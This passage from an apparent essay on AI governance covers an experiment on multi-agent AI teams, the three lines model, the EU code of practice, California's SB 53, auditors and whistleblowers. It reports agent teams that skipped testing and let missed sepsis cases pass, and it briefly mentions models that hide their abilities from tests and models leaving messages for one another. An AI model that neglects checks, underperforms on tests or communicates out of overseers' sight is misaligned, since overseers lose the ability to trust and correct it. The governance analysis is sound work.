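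*Aligning AI Teams* looked for the reason. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating just 27 of those 28, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would have cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

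Teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent running the same model. The gap was about 35 points for two other capable Claude models and five points or less for two less capable ones. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team safe at one task will be safe at another.

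On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on patient records, to discover that it missed people, and to fix it if they did. These differences accounted statistically for about 84% of the gap between the two.

The researchers also varied who was responsible for safety. In one version, they told all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In another, coders had to report any concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. Neither closed the gap on the sepsis task. Naming a single safety lead helped more, though how much depended on the model. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with the manager's written safety requirements. The written requirements did little to increase testing, but they seem to have made the coders more cautious.

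The agents shared a goal and had no careers to protect, yet they still let problems pass, largely because each kept to its own task. This is relevant to human organisations because it shows that shared responsibility can fail without greed, fear or office politics. The interview studies could not show this, because their subjects worked in companies where all three were possible.

These results don't establish how large the effect would be among people. Every agent in a team was a copy of the same Claude model with a narrow assignment, whereas people differ, gossip and remember past accidents. The comparison with a single worker also has no real equivalent at a large developer, because nobody could build a modern AI model alone. The explanation is incomplete even for AI agents. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five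 models. Another AI model judged the behaviours by reading transcripts, and it was given the outcome of each sepsis run beforehand.

The experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* also tested only part of accountability. The safety lead had a clear duty and enough power to carry it out, but never had to explain a decision to anyone who could punish it. In a company, the prospect of punishment might make a safety lead more careful or tempt the lead to hide a problem.

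### Owners, risk staff and auditors

Many large companies assign these duties through the *three lines model*, a broader version of the banks' division between owners, validators and auditors. Product teams are the first line and own the risks. Risk and compliance staff are the second. Internal audit is the third, and it reports to the board so that managers can't suppress its findings.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that AI developers should use this model because it could reveal risks that no team covers, make existing safety practices more effective, and help directors supervise management. Schuett relied on practice in other industries because AI developers had little experience with the model.

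With three lines of defence, one person, perhaps the head of product, would have been responsible for the dangerous chatbot and would have had to explain why the risk seemed acceptable. Risk staff would have decided what the medical tests had to cover, including long conversations. Auditors might have checked ten past launches and found that product managers often changed the warnings after testing had finished. That would have revealed a flaw in the company's design before anyone came to harm, which is the kind of work Thompson wants overseers to do.

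But three lines can also spread responsibility more thinly, with engineers relying on the risk staff and the risk staff relying on the auditors. Many large banks had three lines before the 2008 financial crisis and still took on disastrous risks. The model therefore works best when the first line remains responsible for a bad decision even if the other two lines missed it.

Schuett argued further for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett noted that auditing slows a company down, that senior managers may gain control of the auditors, and that auditors can only report weaknesses they recognise.

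The last limitation may be the most serious for AI. An auditor can easily check whether the company ran a required test, but may be unable to tell whether the test would expose a model that hides its abilities. Internal audit is therefore likely to be better at catching staff who ignore a policy than at finding that a policy doesn't work even when everyone follows it.

### Duties in law and voluntary promises

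Governments have begun to demand some of this structure. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers developers of the most capable models and divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts. *Oversight* means supervising how the company assesses and reduces these risks, and normally belongs to a board committee. *Ownership* means managing the risks, and belongs to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as heads of research or product development. *Monitoring*, which includes support, belongs to another executive, such as a chief risk officer. *Assurance* means checking that the whole process is adequate, and belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

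This is essentially the three lines model with a board committee above it. A company can meet the commitment in other ways, but under this pattern the executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research or product development. OpenAI made Mia Glaese responsible for both research and safety in July 2026, so it would apparently need to put someone else in charge of monitoring.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code also requires companies to give the people in these roles suitable resources. An owner without staff or computing power would be responsible in name only.

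California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more of the design to the developer. A company that develops the most advanced models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's internal governance and its use of outside assessors. The company must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

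SB 53 is therefore aimed at the first kind of decoupling. Before it took effect, a developer that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment, but now it also risks a fine. But developers write the frameworks themselves and may prefer vague promises that are hard to break. The fine is also small compared with the cost of delay. In the first release decision described above, another week of testing cost the developer $8 million.

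At the White House's request, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments made in September.

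| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | White House deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but helps a company to show that it complies with binding law | Binding | Voluntary |
| Who is responsible inside the company | Separate people for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | The company decides, and describes its governance in its framework | An internal safety team |
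| Outside checks | Outside evaluators in many cases, and outside assurance where appropriate | The company describes how it uses outside assessors | An outside auditor |

Several of the six companies already have safety teams, so the first White House deadline may change little for them. Its value will depend on whether the January standards specify what a safety team must be able to do. Otherwise, a company could meet the deadline by renaming an existing group without giving its staff more power.

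### Staff who raise the alarm

These arrangements depend on employees reporting what they know, which can be dangerous for them. Ali and colleagues interviewed someone who had started an AI ethics programme at a technology company and then left. If a serious problem had appeared around a launch, this employee would have been the one to expose it, with no protection from the company. Other interviewees said that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds often felt such pressure more strongly.

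SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports at least every quarter, so executives cannot legally keep those reports from the board.

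The protection covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. It would probably cover a tester who studies biological weapons, but perhaps not an engineer who discovers the same danger by chance while preparing training data. California's general whistleblower law may still protect the engineer, since it covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. But a model can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law, which leaves an important gap, especially at companies that rely on ordinary engineers to notice safety problems.

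Anonymity can also offer little protection. If only four people tested a model for dangerous biological skills, their manager will have a good idea who complained about the tests. The EU code gives companies a broader way to show they take the problem seriously. They can survey staff anonymously about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, which may reveal that a team is afraid to speak up before any of its members has to become a whistleblower.

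Whistleblowing works best when one person knows that something is badly wrong. It can expose an executive who overrules a safety test or a company that ignores its framework. It is much less useful when many people share a decision, because each may have seen only a small part of the problem. The OpenAI staff who noticed models leaving messages for one another in May 2026 had no obvious reason to expect an attack on another company in July, and they would not have learned what other teams had seen even with better whistleblower protection.

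### What an outside auditor can add

An outside auditor could put such pieces together if the company gives access to them. Outsiders also have less reason to protect a launch or a colleague, but they know less about the company and may not realise what to ask to see. Thompson's conflict between independence and knowledge is the best argument for having both internal and outside auditors and letting them compare findings without the managers present.

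The order of the White House deadlines is a little strange, since companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. In the meantime, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own policy, but has no common standard for judging whether the policy is good enough. A cautious company with strict rules could receive a worse report than a careless company with easy ones.

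Auditors also can't make anyone act on their advice. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that were not carried out. Some of those recommendations may have been impractical, but a company that pays for an audit and ignores it looks safer without becoming so. If the company also chooses the auditor, it can hire a more lenient one next year. It would help if the auditor reported to the board and the company had to publish its response to each serious finding, including its reasons for rejecting any.

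### Can more oversight mean less control?

By early 2027 a large developer may have a safety team, a risk executive, internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee. Frimpong's Governance Inversion Hypothesis is that adding such units can leave a company with less control over its AI. As regulation expands, companies add committees and policies. This spreads authority across departments, creates bodies that exist mostly for show, increases dependence on outside suppliers, and slows decisions until nobody dares to act.

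The hypothesis goes further than decoupling because it predicts that the new committees will do harm. This is partly plausible. If a faulty model is harming users and five bodies have to discuss it before anyone can switch it off, the organisation may act too late.

As with reviewers at a release gate, adding bodies can weaken or strengthen control, depending on whether one body can act alone. Suppose that each of five bodies, judging independently, would recognise a dangerous system 80% of the time. If all five must agree to stop it, the chance of stopping it falls from 80% for a single body to 33%. If any one of them can stop it, the chance rises to almost 100%, but more safe systems are stopped too. If each body would wrongly stop a safe system 5% of the time, the five together would stop 23% of safe systems.

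Frimpong does not measure any of this, but sets out six propositions, described as exploratory, and suggests signs that researchers could look for, such as overlapping committees and slow decisions during incidents. Researchers could measure such delays fairly easily by timing a few dozen companies on the same emergency drill.

The evidence only partially supports the hypothesis. In *Aligning AI Teams*, giving each coder a separate reviewer did not reliably make teams as safe as a single agent, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. Extra oversight can therefore achieve little, but this does not show that it reduces control. By contrast, Deng and colleagues report that formal policies and oversight committees have given some practitioners more support and clearer instructions.

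The first of the six propositions is also too general. It links growing regulatory pressure to more thinly spread authority, but some rules can concentrate authority instead. The EU code calls for named executives to be responsible for severe risks, which should have that effect if a company takes it seriously. The White House deadlines carry more of the risk Frimpong describes, because a company can meet them by adding a team and an auditor without changing who makes decisions. A company that does this could record, before its next launch, whether the new team can stop a release by itself and which executive must explain the decision if the team doesn't stop it.
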